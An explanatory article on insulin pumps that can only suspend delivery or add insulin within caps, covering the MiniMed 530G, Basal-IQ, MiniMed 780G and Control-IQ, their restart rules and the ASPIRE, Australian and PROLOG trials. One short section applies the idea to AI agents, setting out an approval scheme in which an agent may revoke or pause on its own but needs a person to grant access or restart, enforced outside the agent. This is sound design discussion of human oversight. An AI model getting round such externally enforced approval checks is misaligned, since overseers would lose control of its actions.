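# One-directional limits on automation: closed-loop drug delivery and AI agents

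## What a one-directional limit on automation is

A one-directional limit on automation is a rule that lets a machine act alone only when its action moves a system toward a state defined as safer, and requires a person for everything else. Designers of drug-delivery devices have used such limits where too much of a drug does harm quickly. For example, the MiniMed 530G, an insulin pump that Medtronic brought to the US market in September 2013, can stop insulin by itself but cannot add any beyond what the patient has programmed.

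People with type 1 diabetes cannot make enough insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it for life. A pump delivers insulin in a slow background flow, called the basal rate, and in larger single doses, called boluses, mostly at meals. On the 530G, the patient sets both. A sensor under the skin sends the pump an estimate of the glucose level every five minutes, and the pump compares it with a threshold that the patient has chosen between 60 and 90 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). According to the *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2015) for this pump from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves such devices, a low value sets off an alarm and a siren, and the patient may accept or cancel a stop in insulin delivery. If nobody responds, the pump delivers no insulin for two hours and then resumes the basal rate.

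The main reason for letting the pump stop insulin without approval is that too much insulin generally does harm faster than too little. Too much causes hypoglycaemia (blood glucose low enough to be dangerous, here usually below 70 mg/dL), and *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* (Elleri, Dunger and Hovorka, 2011) reports that low readings sustained for two to four hours may lead to seizures. Too little causes high glucose and eventually ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. According to *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*, hypoglycaemia is the greatest risk in the short term and high glucose a longer-term one. A person with severe hypoglycaemia may also be unconscious when the alarm sounds, so a pump that needed permission to stop would be of little use to the people in most danger. By contrast, Elleri and colleagues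 knew in 2011 of only mild rebounds in glucose after temporary stops.

Sensor quality was a further reason for caution. According to FDA's 2012 guidance on artificial pancreas systems, sensors were not yet good enough to replace finger-prick blood tests, and FDA told users of the 530G not to adjust their insulin based on a sensor value. The pump may nevertheless stop insulin delivery based on the same value. A falsely high value that led to extra insulin could cause hypoglycaemia, while a single falsely low one deprives the patient of two hours of background insulin. FDA does not give this as its reason for treating the two cases differently, but it is a natural way to read the two rules together.

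### The closed loop and the place of confirmation

Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop because a sensor reading automatically changes what the device delivers, and the delivery changes the next reading. FDA's 2023 guidance for manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology*, describes the device as a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator (the part that delivers the drug), with the patient's body completing the loop. On the 530G, the sensor measures glucose in the fluid around the cells, the algorithm for stopping insulin does little more than compare the reading with the threshold, and the actuator is a motor that pushes insulin out of a reservoir.

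The patient is the least predictable part. Meals, exercise and illness all shift glucose while the loop is running, and insulin already delivered keeps working after the pump stops. Elleri and colleagues put the delay in absorbing insulin from under the skin at roughly 30 to 100 minutes, so glucose may keep falling for a while after a stop.

Sources differ on whether a pump that suspends insulin counts as a closed-loop system. The 2012 FDA guidance lists such pumps alongside "closed loop control systems", as if the two were separate, while Elleri and colleagues call the suspend function the first commercial application of closed-loop delivery. The wider sense fits the 530G, but its loop closes on only one side of the threshold. Above the threshold, the sensor value doesn't change insulin delivery, and the patient controls it by hand.

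Confirmation is a person's explicit approval of an action the algorithm proposes, without which the machine cannot carry it out. The 530G needs no confirmation to stop insulin delivery. *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of a closely related pump that also needed no confirmation to stop.

The alarm gives the patient a veto, meaning that the action goes ahead unless the patient stops it. If the pump required confirmation instead, it would not act until the patient agreed. Medtronic let the pump stop insulin unless the patient overrides it, but left every increase above the programmed rate to the patient. A patient who sleeps through the alarm therefore gets less insulin and never an extra dose.

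### Caps and fallback modes

A cap is a fixed bound on the size, rate, total or duration of what automation may do alone. A device can have caps without any one-directional limit. The 2012 FDA guidance distinguishes pumps that only reduce or suspend insulin from two other kinds of system. Control-to-range systems adjust insulin up or down when glucose reaches or approaches the edge of a set range, and control-to-target systems try to hold glucose at a chosen level all the time. According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for Medtronic's later MiniMed 780G, that model can adjust delivery automatically as well as suspend it. When a machine may move in both directions, much of the safety has to come from caps. FDA's 2023 guidance suggests several, including upper and lower limits on delivery, a limit on how fast delivery changes, and a limit on total delivery over time that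 counts any drug the body has not yet responded to.

Suppose a patient's basal rate is 1 unit of insulin an hour and a two-directional pump may go up to 2. A sensor that reads falsely high for four hours could lead that pump to deliver 4 units too many. The same fault can't make a stop-only pump exceed the programmed rate, although it can hide a real low and so prevent a stop. A pump can also limit both the direction and the duration of its automatic actions. The 530G can only stop insulin on its own, and each stop lasts at most two hours.

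A fallback mode is the state a device enters when it detects a fault, such as a disconnected sensor, and stops automatic control. The patient may be well when this happens. The device can still deliver the drug in this mode, and in one of FDA's examples it does so at a preset level. A one-directional limit uses a measurement to determine which direction is safer. After a sensor fault that measurement is missing, so the designers have to choose the fallback state in advance.

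### Four questions to ask of any such limit

Four questions help to compare limits of this kind in pumps, aircraft and software. They need careful answers even for the 530G, which is a simple device.

1. Which measured variable defines "safer"? On the 530G it is sensor glucose, which stands in for blood glucose, which in turn stands in for the harm itself. Less insulin is safer only while glucose is low. In a patient whose glucose is already high, the same action makes matters worse. (Mathematicians can write the safer states down as a formal set; the pump has one number and a threshold.)
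2. Which actions are free? The pump may suspend insulin without confirmation. Setting the basal rate, giving a bolus and cancelling a stop all belong to the patient.
3. How far may the machine go, and for how long? It may cut delivery to zero for two hours. If nobody has responded to the alarm, a lockout follows, meaning a period in which the machine cannot repeat the action. Here it lasts four hours from the moment insulin resumes.
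4. Who may restart? The pump restarts itself after two hours, at the programmed basal rate, and the patient may restart it sooner.

When nobody responds, the lockout limits the 530G to withholding insulin for at most two hours in every six. Once the patient accepts a stop, however, FDA notes that the pump may stop again after as little as five minutes of delivery, and may repeat this for as long as the patient keeps accepting and the readings stay low. At the shortest setting, the pump can withhold insulin for 120 minutes out of every 125.

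The machine is thus allowed to do more when a person is involved. This is sensible if the patient checks each low reading with a blood test, but less sensible if automation bias (the tendency to trust an automated system's output without checking it) leads the patient to accept every stop out of habit. FDA warns that repeated stops, especially after a mistaken first one, raise the risk of severe high glucose and possibly ketoacidosis.

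A restart rule sets when delivery or activity resumes after an automatic stop, and whether the machine or a person resumes it. Resuming insulin moves the patient back toward the danger that the limit is meant to prevent. The 530G resumes it without confirmation, so it is not one-directional in the strictest sense. However, it returns only to a rate that the patient has already chosen, and a pump that stayed off until somebody woke up could leave a patient without insulin for most of a night.

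The trial by Bergenstal and colleagues illustrates the compromise. When two-hour overnight insulin suspensions ended, 33.1% of sensor values were still below 70 mg/dL. Two hours after insulin resumed, only 3.9% were, but 26.0% were above 200 mg/dL. The investigators did not know who had eaten in the meantime. Two years earlier, in *The Content of Investigational Device Exemption (IDE) and Premarket Approval (PMA) Applications* (2011), a draft guidance on pumps that suspend insulin, FDA had asked manufacturers to state the conditions for stopping and, separately, the conditions for restarting and the rate at which insulin would return.

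### Needless stops and missed dangers

With any limit of this kind, the machine may act when there is no danger or fail to act when there is. FDA describes both errors for the 530G. A sensor error can cause the pump to miss low glucose and keep delivering insulin, or to stop while glucose is above the threshold, which may lead to high glucose and a build-up of ketones, the acids that cause ketoacidosis. A better sensor reduces both errors, while moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other.

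A rough calculation shows how often sensor error could cause a false stop. Bergenstal and colleagues report that sensor values in their trial differed from reference blood values by 13.6% on average. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17%. The calculation assumes a patient whose true glucose is 60 mg/dL at 30 of 1,000 readings and 100 mg/dL at the other 970. With the threshold at 70, a true value of 100 produces a false low when the sensor reads at least 30 mg/dL too low. An error of that size is about 1.8 standard deviations and happens a little under 4% of the time, or at about 38 of the 970 normal readings. The same method gives the rest of the table, in which each reading at or below the threshold counts as one stop.

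| Threshold (mg/dL) | Lows caught (of 30) | Lows missed | Needless stops (of 970) | Share of stops that are needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15 | 15 | 9 | 38% |
| 70 | 25 | 5 | 38 | 60% |
| 80 | 29 | 1 | 116 | 80% |

At 70 mg/dL, most of the stops are needless, even though the sensor is rarely wrong about a normal level. Normal readings are so common that a small error rate among them causes more stops than the real lows do. If lows were ten times rarer, about 94% of stops would be needless with the same sensor and threshold. In the table, raising the threshold from 60 to 70 adds about three needless stops for every additional low caught, and raising it from 70 to 80 adds about twenty. Whether twenty is too many depends on how much worse a missed low is than a needless stop, which is a medical judgement.

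The example is much simpler than reality. Real glucose takes every value in between, and real errors persist. A badly calibrated sensor may read low for hours and cause repeated needless stops. In the trial, the pumps stopped automatically an average of 2.08 times per patient per day, and Bergenstal and colleagues found that 56.3% of the stops lasted less than five minutes. Such short stops suggest that patients who were awake often stepped in, but we cannot tell from these figures how many of the alarms were false.

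### Why the idea attracts designers of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks using software tools, and its designers face a similar choice about confirmation. Requiring approval for every step slows the work, and the person approving may stop reading the requests. Without any approval, a mistake can do damage before anybody notices. A one-directional limit is a compromise in which the agent could revoke a password, pause a job or isolate a file on its own, but would need a person's approval to grant access, restart the job or release the file. The limit could hold even when the agent's judgement was poor, provided that software outside the agent enforced it and somebody had correctly sorted the actions into those that need approval and those that don't. Applying the idea from insulin pumps to AI agents is an inference, and the sorting is probably its weakest point.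 An insulin pump controls one drug using one reading, whereas pausing a job may be harmless on one computer but cut off a hospital's patient records on another.

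## Insulin pumps that can only stop delivery

Too much insulin does harm faster than too little, mainly because the brain needs a constant supply of glucose from the blood. A large overdose can cause unconsciousness within hours, and occasionally death. When insulin is lacking, the body burns fat instead of glucose and produces ketones, but these take time to build up. Pump users have less time than people who inject, because a pump normally delivers only rapid-acting insulin and the patient has no long-acting dose in reserve. FDA notes that glucose can rise quickly once delivery stops, so a pump must not stay off for long.

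### The MiniMed 530G over one night

Suppose a patient goes to bed with the 530G's threshold at 70 mg/dL and a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, and the sensor reading falls below 70 at 1 a.m. The alarm and siren sound. According to FDA, what happens during the rest of the night depends on how the patient responds. Some times below are ranges because the patient chooses how soon a low-glucose alert may repeat, from 5 to 60 minutes.

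| Patient's response | Insulin delivery | Earliest next automatic stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | Off until 3 a.m., then back to the basal rate | 7 a.m., however low the readings are |
| Accepts the stop | Off until 3 a.m., then back to the basal rate | 3:05 to 4 a.m. |
| Cancels the stop | Continues at the basal rate | 1:05 to 2 a.m. |

The four-hour lockout applies only when nobody responds. If the readings stayed low for eight hours, a patient who slept through the alarms would receive 4 of the 8 programmed units. A patient on the shortest alert setting who accepted every stop would receive a quarter of a unit.

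FDA does not explain the difference. Presumably a patient who can press a button can also test their blood glucose and eat some sugar, which is what doctors tell patients to do. FDA approved the feature for stopping insulin when the user cannot respond to the alarm, not for treating hypoglycaemia. The pump still allows a user to keep accepting stops and do nothing else, which is outside the approved use. Medtronic kept the same rules in the later MiniMed 630G, on the US market since August 2016. Its safeguard against repeated stops is a warning in the user guide, which FDA quotes, that they can result in "very limited insulin delivery".

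The two-hour cap also depends on the software that enforces it. In ASPIRE, the trial by Bergenstal and colleagues, 15 automatic stops lasted longer than 122 minutes, outside the product's specification. Most overran by a few minutes, but FDA reports that four stops, all in one patient, lasted between about 4.7 and 6.8 hours. The patient was not harmed, and FDA says the cause has since been fixed.

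### Stopping before glucose is low

The 530G stops insulin only once glucose is low, and insulin already under the skin continues to lower it after that. For the night-time stops in ASPIRE that lasted the full two hours, FDA gives an average sensor reading of 109 mg/dL an hour before the stop and 66 when it began. The average stayed below 70 for about an hour after delivery stopped and had reached only 93 when insulin resumed. It then kept rising, to 174 three hours after the restart, because missing insulin also has a delayed effect.

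Predictive suspension is an attempt to stop earlier. Basal-IQ, which FDA approved in June 2018, is software for an insulin pump made by the Californian company Tandem. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* sets out its rules, which the software applies every five minutes:

1. Stop insulin if the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL.
2. Stop insulin if the software predicts a level below 80 mg/dL in 30 minutes.
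3. Resume as soon as a reading is higher than the one before it.
4. Resume if the prediction is back above 80 mg/dL, even without a rise.
5. Resume once insulin has been off for 120 minutes in any 150.

FDA doesn't give the prediction formula, so this example assumes a straight line. If glucose is falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, the predicted drop over the next half hour is 30 mg/dL, and Basal-IQ would stop delivery just below 110. A 530G with its threshold at 70 would stop delivery about 40 minutes later. At a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, Basal-IQ would by then have withheld two-thirds of a unit that the 530G would have delivered.

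The third rule can restart insulin while glucose is still low, for example when a reading of 62 is followed by one of 64. This is less risky than it seems because insulin delivered then has most of its effect later, when glucose will probably be higher. The rule also keeps stops short. In the trial that supported approval, FDA reports a median of five stops a day and a median stop length of 10 minutes. The 530G, by contrast, restarts after a set time unless the patient intervenes.

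Medtronic's predictive pump, the MiniMed 640G, adds a second condition. According to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, glucose must be less than 70 mg/dL above a low limit that the user sets, and the pump must predict that glucose will come within 20 mg/dL of that limit in half an hour. With the limit at 60 mg/dL, the pump stops insulin only when glucose is below 130 and predicted to reach 80 within half an hour. Delivery resumes within two hours if the user does nothing. *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes* sorts predictive pumps by when they restart: after a fixed interval, when glucose starts to rise, or when the predicted level is high enough.

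None of these pumps can remove insulin already in the body, and Basal-IQ does not stop every dose still being delivered. Making Diabetes Easier (2021) explains in training slides for the pump that a bolus already under way continues during a stop, although the pump cancels the rest of an extended bolus (a dose spread over a longer time). FDA adds that Basal-IQ is unavailable while a standard bolus is running. A patient who takes 10 units for a meal and then doesn't eat it will receive all 10, and the pump can afterwards withhold only the background flow, perhaps 1 unit an hour. Large mistakes tend to be boluses. One patient in ASPIRE's control group had a seizure several hours after taking too much insulin to correct a high reading.

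### When the sensor signal is lost

Basal-IQ also resumes the basal rate if insulin is off and the pump receives no sensor data for 10 minutes. This seems wrong at first, because the last readings were low or falling, and giving insulin is the action that a one-directional limit is supposed to guard against.

The rule makes sense if the default state is the patient's programmed rate rather than zero. An ordinary pump would have delivered that rate all night, so a lost signal leaves the patient no worse off than someone whose pump can't suspend delivery. If the default were zero, the patient would miss insulin during every gap in the signal, and gaps are common. The FDA reports that the median participant in the Basal-IQ trial used the sensor 95% of the time, which leaves more than an hour a day without it.

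The 120-minute cap would eventually have ended such a stop. Tandem chose the stricter 10-minute rule, under which a stop continues only as long as fresh readings support it. The drawback is that a patient whose glucose really is falling starts to receive insulin again just when the sensor can no longer raise an alarm. In an hour without a signal, the pump would deliver insulin for 50 minutes, or about 0.8 units at a basal rate of 1 unit an hour.

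Several newer systems, which can also add insulin, return to a similar default when sensor data are lost. According to a July 2026 comparison chart from the US association of diabetes educators (ADCES, 2026), Tandem's current pumps deliver the programmed basal rates, and a pump called twiist goes back to them within 30 minutes. The Omnipod 5 instead enters a limited mode, in which it delivers a constant rate chosen by its algorithm, whatever glucose does. It can also enter this mode after a prolonged suspension, in which case it keeps delivering insulin but returns to full automation only when the user clears an alarm.

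### The ASPIRE trial

ASPIRE gives the most detailed evidence on threshold suspension. Bergenstal and colleagues screened 414 people with type 1 diabetes and enrolled 320 in a trial period of at least two weeks. To continue, a patient needed at least two night-time episodes in which the sensor read 65 mg/dL or less for more than 20 minutes and nobody touched the pump. The investigators then randomly assigned 247 people to three months with the suspend feature (121) or without it (126). Both groups wore the same sensor, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the automatic stop. Patients in the suspend group had to keep the feature on from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. and could also use it during the day.

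The main measure of benefit was the area under the curve, which combines how far glucose fell below the cut-off with how long it stayed there. For example, ten minutes at 10 mg/dL below the cut-off counts as 100. The table gives the main results.

| Outcome | Suspend group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Average area per night-time low (mg/dL × minutes) | 980 | 1,568 |
| Night-time lows per patient per week | 1.5 | 2.2 |
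| Average length of a night-time low | 85 minutes | 119 minutes |
| Night-time readings below 70 mg/dL | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Night-time readings below 50 mg/dL | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Readings above 180 mg/dL, day and night | 31.1% | 30.0% |
| Episodes of severe hypoglycaemia | 0 | 4 |

The area was 37.5% smaller with the feature on, and night-time lows were 31.8% less frequent. The area shrank mostly because the lows were much shorter. They were hardly any shallower, as the average lowest reading was 50.4 mg/dL with the feature and 48.8 without it. This pattern is expected from a pump that acts only after glucose has fallen.

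Severe hypoglycaemia, defined as a coma, a seizure or a need for medical help, occurred four times in the control group and never in the group using the feature. This is limited evidence that the feature helped, because all four cases would fall in the control group about 7% of the time even if it had no effect. In one of the four cases, the lowest sensor reading was 76 mg/dL, so a pump with its threshold at 70 would have kept delivering insulin.

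The investigators also had to show that the stops did not worsen overall glucose control. They measured this with glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. It was unchanged in the suspend group and fell by 0.04 percentage points in the control group. The upper end of the confidence interval for the difference was 0.15 points, below the 0.4 that the investigators had set as the acceptable limit. Bergenstal and colleagues concluded that the feature reduced night-time hypoglycaemia without raising glycated haemoglobin. Medtronic paid for the trial, employed three of the ten authors, and helped collect and analyse the data.

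FDA agreed that the trial had met both goals but did not accept either conclusion. The feature only had to be on at night, for three months, too little exposure to show its full effect on glycated haemoglobin. FDA also objected that a low sensor reading is not the same as hypoglycaemia, which is a clinical diagnosis. And since every patient had a record of night-time lows, the benefit might be smaller in people who rarely have them.

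The most serious problem is probably that the same sensor triggered the stops and measured how well they worked. If it read too low in a patient whose glucose was normal, the pump would stop insulin, glucose would rise, and the false low would end sooner than in the control group, which the trial would count as a benefit. Randomisation does not remove this problem, because the feature shortens false lows as well as real ones. The published results don't show how much of the 37.5% reduction comes from this. But readings below 50 mg/dL also fell, and a false low in that range requires a large sensor error, which suggests that a good part of the reduction is real.

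Fear of hypoglycaemia is itself a burden, and a pump that acts during sleep might ease it. ASPIRE found no difference between its groups on a standard questionnaire about this fear. *Fear of hypoglycemia*, a review, describes a trial called CGM TIME in which the parents of 144 children filled in a similar questionnaire before treatment and after 12 months on a pump with the suspend feature. Their fear fell significantly. Families in CGM TIME had four times as long to get used to the pump as participants in ASPIRE, which may explain the different results. But CGM TIME compared the same people before and after, so the sensor, the alarms or a year's experience could also account for the fall.

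### The Australian trial

An Australian trial, published in JAMA in 2013, measured events that matter more directly to patients: severe hypoglycaemia, meaning a seizure or coma, and moderate hypoglycaemia, meaning an episode in which the patient needed somebody's help. Investigators randomly assigned 95 people, with an average age of 18.6, to six months on an ordinary pump or on a pump with a sensor and automatic suspension. After statistical adjustment, the combined rate was 34.2 events per 100 patient-months on the ordinary pump and 9.5 with suspension, a ratio of 3.6 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.5). Glycated haemoglobin did not change in either group, and nobody developed ketoacidosis.

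The result depends heavily on this adjustment. Before treatment, the suspend group had 129.6 events per 100 patient-months and the ordinary-pump group had 20.7, a roughly sixfold difference that arose by chance. Over the trial, the unadjusted figure fell from 175 to 35 in the suspend group and from 28 to 16 in the other, so the suspend group still had more events at the end. The suspend group's proportional improvement was much larger, but people whose recent record is unusually bad tend to improve whatever treatment they get. With fewer than 50 people in each arm, a few patients with very frequent episodes could also account for much of the difference.

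A second problem is that the comparison group used a pump alone, so the trial tested the sensor, its alarms and the automatic stop together. A parent who hears a low-glucose alarm and brings juice prevents an episode just as well as the pump does. ASPIRE avoids this problem by giving everyone a sensor, but its outcomes are weaker. The two trials support each other to some extent, but neither settles the question alone.

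Newswise's *Sensor augmented insulin pump therapy reduces rate of severe hypoglycemic events* reports the investigators' view that the feature helps the people most at risk, those who no longer notice the warning signs of low blood sugar. A pump that stops delivery without needing a response from the user has its clearest advantage in this group. The Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation paid for part of the trial, and Medtronic supplied the pumps and sensors through an unrestricted grant.

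### PROLOG and the predictive pump

PROLOG, the trial of Basal-IQ, used a crossover design. Each participant spent three weeks with Basal-IQ on and three weeks with the same pump and sensor but Basal-IQ off, in random order. The trial randomised 103 people aged 6 to 72, more than half of them under 18, and 102 finished. Because each person served as their own comparison, the kind of imbalance that weakened the Australian trial matters much less here.

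Tandem Diabetes Care announced a 31% relative reduction in time below 70 mg/dL with Basal-IQ, and no rebound in high glucose. The 31% matches the averages in FDA's summary, which are 4.5% of readings without Basal-IQ and 3.1% with it, a difference of about 20 minutes a day. The medians, which are less affected by a few people with very frequent lows, are 3.2% and 2.6%, a reduction of only about 19%. People with many lows seem to have gained the most. Without Basal-IQ, 32 participants spent at least 5% of their time below 70 mg/dL, but only 14 did with it. Average glucose was 159 mg/dL in both periods.

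FDA says the trial was not designed to collect evidence of clinical effectiveness, so it did not treat these figures as proof of benefit. It approved Basal-IQ on the narrower ground that the software stops and resumes insulin as intended and appears at least as safe as the same pump without it.

A single stop is harder to judge when the pump acts on a prediction. In half of the stops in PROLOG, the sensor reading never went below about 82 mg/dL, and it is impossible to tell afterwards whether the pump prevented a low or none was coming. FDA's summary includes a test that avoids this problem. Tandem ran the algorithm on stored sensor data from 109 people whose insulin it had not controlled, and compared each decision with laboratory blood measurements. A stop counted as correct if blood glucose fell below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes.

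The algorithm made 1,518 correct stops and 240 false ones, and missed 51. About one stop in seven was needless, compared with 60% in the previous section's rough calculation for a threshold of 70. The rate is lower partly because this test uses a more generous definition of a low and counts a long stop as several correct decisions. The algorithm was less accurate at restarting insulin. Of its 281 decisions to resume, 62 (22%) were wrong. It also missed 191 opportunities to restart at the first chance, and was still missing 37 ten minutes later. FDA judged the errors acceptable because the software makes a new decision every five minutes, so a wrong one should not last long.

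In the PROLOG trial, Basal-IQ withheld basal insulin for far less time than its cap allowed. The cap permits more than 19 hours of suspension in a day, but the median daily total was 90 minutes, and the highest for any participant on any day was just under nine hours. Participants received about 1.2 units, or roughly 6%, less basal insulin a day with Basal-IQ on.

### Ketones and repeated stops

The main argument against automatic stops concerns ketones. The ASPIRE investigators, Bergenstal and colleagues, described blood ketone levels as similar in the two groups. FDA saw a trend towards higher levels in the suspend group in the same data and required the labelling to mention it.

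Patients tested their urine for ketones every morning. The test found at least a trace 5.2% of the time in the suspend group and 3.8% of the time in the control group. Bergenstal and colleagues reported how often the test found no ketones and how often it found large amounts, which turned up in 0.2% of tests in both groups. The groups differed in the categories between, which are in FDA's summary. Moderate amounts, for example, turned up in 0.53% of tests in the suspend group and 0.27% in the control group.

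Patients also tested their blood when glucose was above 300 mg/dL. The averages were close, at 0.31 millimoles per litre in the suspend group and 0.28 in the control group, but the suspend group made 340 measurements and the control group 242. Bergenstal and colleagues give percentages that work out to about 30 readings above 0.6 in the suspend group and 17 in the control group. The trial used that level in defining severe high glucose. Comparing averages hides this difference, because an average does not change when the same kind of reading happens more often. The suspend group may also have tested more conscientiously, which would produce the same pattern.

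The most alarming figure is also the least reliable. Among patients with nausea, vomiting or abdominal pain, FDA counts 24 ketone measurements in the suspend group, averaging 0.65, and 3 in the control group, averaging 0.13. However, 15 of the 24 came from one person whose pain was due to gallstones, and the remaining nine are too few to support any conclusion.

Neither group had a reported case of ketoacidosis, but the FDA points out that doctors did not always do the blood tests that would have confirmed one. The trial was also too small to show that the risk is low. The suspend group's roughly 30 patient-years without a case are statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one case per ten patients a year. For PROLOG, with about six patient-years on Basal-IQ, the corresponding upper limit is one case per two patients a year. PROLOG did find almost the same number of days with raised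 ketones in both periods, 99 with Basal-IQ and 95 without, which is mildly reassuring about short stops in delivery.

In the ASPIRE trial, patients spent about 40 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL and about 16 more minutes above 180. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps to automatically tune the basal insulin infusion in diabetes therapy*, a review, also finds fewer lows and slightly more high glucose across the trials of Medtronic's threshold feature. For most patients the benefit outweighs the harm, because 40 minutes of low glucose is more dangerous than 16 minutes of moderately high glucose. FDA also concluded that the benefits probably outweigh the risks.

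That judgement is about averages, but FDA's warning about repeated stops concerns patients whose results an average can hide. FDA adds that the risks of high glucose may be greater in people whose diabetes is less well controlled than that of ASPIRE's participants, whose glycated haemoglobin averaged about 7.2% at the start. The trial excluded anyone recently treated in hospital or an emergency room for uncontrolled diabetes, so it could not show how the feature works in the people most likely to develop ketoacidosis.

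Data from ordinary use could fill this gap, but there is little of it. *Utility and precision evidence of technology in the treatment of type 1 diabetes*, a 2023 systematic review, found 11 studies of suspension with 1,130 participants in total, and only one was observational. Manufacturers paid for five of the trials and gave equipment or other support to three more. Earlier studies of Medtronic's feature, one of them a retrospective analysis, suggest that patients in ASPIRE used it in a typical way. Bergenstal and colleagues report that in those studies 45 to 55% of stops lasted ten minutes or less, and 11 to 13% ran for the full two hours. In ASPIRE, 9.4% ran for the full two hours. FDA wrote in 2018 that the long-term risks of Basal-IQ were unclear because the trials were too small and too short to detect uncommon events such as ketoacidosis.

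## Insulin pumps that can add insulin within caps

A pump that can only stop delivery cannot lower high glucose, and most patients spend far more time with high glucose than with low. In ASPIRE, the trial of the 530G's suspend feature, about 30% of readings were above 180 mg/dL in both groups. Lowering high glucose takes extra insulin, and from 2016 manufacturers let pumps deliver it automatically. According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) for Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, the agency approved the earlier MiniMed 670G in September 2016 for people aged 14 and over. The 670G could raise the basal rate as well as cut it. Tandem followed Basal-IQ with Control-IQ, which FDA authorised in December 2019.

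Engineers call these systems hybrid closed loops because they adjust background insulin automatically but rely on the user to announce meals and confirm meal doses. Caps on how much insulin the system can add replaced the earlier ban on adding any.

The 530G used sensor readings only to stop insulin, but these newer pumps also use them to give insulin. On the 780G, patients in manual mode must still base their doses on a finger-prick test, but in automatic mode the pump may add insulin using the sensor alone. This is probably because a patient who trusts one bad reading may give several units at once, while the pump mostly gives small amounts and gets a new reading five minutes later.

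### How the MiniMed 780G adds insulin

The 780G's automatic mode, which Medtronic calls SmartGuard, can add insulin in two ways. It can raise the basal rate, as well as lower or stop it, to bring glucose toward a target of 100, 110 or 120 mg/dL. It can also give correction doses, which are boluses meant to bring down high glucose. According to MiniMed's product page *SmartGuard technology*, corrections start when the automatic basal rate has reached its maximum and glucose is above 120 mg/dL. The pump can then give one every five minutes.

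The patient doesn't have to approve any of this. Medtronic's *MiniMed 780G System User Guide* explains that a parent can lock the pump to stop a child from giving a bolus, and that automatic corrections continue while it is locked. The maximum basal rate the patient programs doesn't apply either, because SmartGuard sets its own.

The main check on the pump is a limit on how long it can stay at its maximum or minimum basal rate. The pump prompts the user for a finger-prick reading after seven hours at the maximum, or after three to six hours at the minimum, depending on why delivery is so low. The limit is therefore shorter for giving too little insulin, which a one-directional limit would treat as the safe direction. Medtronic does not give its reasons, but a long period at either rate can be a sign of a fault. Hours at the maximum suggest that the sensor reads too high or that insulin is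 not reaching the body, and hours at the minimum suggest that the sensor reads too low. FDA considers a mistaken two-hour stop unlikely to cause serious ketosis (a raised level of ketones), but a six-hour stop is riskier.

If the patient doesn't supply the reading, or the sensor signal is lost, the pump switches to what FDA calls "safe basal" delivery, a fixed rate based on the patient's recent insulin use and chosen to keep the risk of hypoglycaemia low. FDA limits this to 90 minutes. If the fault clears in that time, automatic control resumes. Otherwise, the pump goes to manual mode and delivers the basal rate the patient has programmed.

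Medtronic's user guide gives four hours instead of 90 minutes, with a countdown on the screen. FDA repeated the 90-minute figure in its December 2025 *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* for two faster-acting insulins, so the age of the earlier document does not fully explain the conflict. FDA's table may have carried over a figure from an earlier model. If a patient's sensor fails at 1 a.m., manual mode would start at 2:30 a.m. according to FDA and at about 5 a.m. according to Medtronic.

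In manual mode, the older stop-only features return to the patient's previous settings, although they need a working sensor. Returning to automatic control takes a new finger-prick reading. So the 780G does have a one-directional limit on the automation itself. The pump can switch out of automatic control without permission, but it needs a person to switch back.

The pump also needs an estimate of how much insulin is still working in the body, because it accounts for that insulin when it calculates a dose. After a complete reset, a software update or a manual stop of four hours or more, SmartGuard is unavailable for five hours while the pump rebuilds its estimate. The pump cannot account for insulin that the patient injects by hand, and there is a boxed warning against using SmartGuard for some time after an injection.

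Some errors get past these checks because they look like ordinary high glucose. Paracetamol, for example, can make the sensor read falsely high, which would lead the pump to give too much insulin. Medtronic tells patients who take it to set a temporary target of 150 mg/dL for up to eight hours, which reduces automatic basal delivery and turns off corrections. This precaution depends on patients remembering that some cold remedies contain paracetamol.

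### One correction dose on Control-IQ

Control-IQ predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts the basal rate every five minutes to keep the predicted level between 112.5 and 160 mg/dL. If it predicts a level above 180 mg/dL, it can also give a correction bolus. According to Tandem Diabetes Care, the software calculates the dose that would bring glucose to 110 mg/dL and delivers 60% of it, but cannot do so within 60 minutes of another bolus, including one that the user gave or cancelled. The German Diabetes Society's fact sheet *Tandem t slimX2 with Control IQ* (2022) also lists a maximum of 6 units per correction.

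Suppose the software predicts a glucose level of 260 mg/dL. One unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and no earlier insulin is still active.

1. The prediction is 150 mg/dL above the target of 110.
2. A full correction would be 150 ÷ 50 = 3 units.
3. Control-IQ gives 60% of that, or 1.8 units, well below the 6-unit maximum.
4. The dose should lower glucose by 90 mg/dL, to about 170.

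If one unit from an earlier dose were still active, the full correction would be 2 units and the automatic dose would be 1.2 units. Subtracting active insulin matters when a sensor reads too high for hours, because each hourly correction is then reduced by what remains of the last one.

Withholding 40% of the correction protects the patient if the prediction is too high. If the true figure were 200 mg/dL rather than 260, a full 3 units would lower the patient's glucose to 50, which is dangerous, while 1.8 units would lower it to 110. In this example, the prediction could be up to 100 mg/dL too high before the automatic dose alone caused a reading below 70, compared with 40 mg/dL for a full correction.

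The 6-unit maximum matters much less for this patient. It applies only when the full correction is more than 10 units, which would require a predicted glucose above 610 mg/dL. A patient who needs one unit for every 20 mg/dL would reach the maximum at 310 mg/dL.

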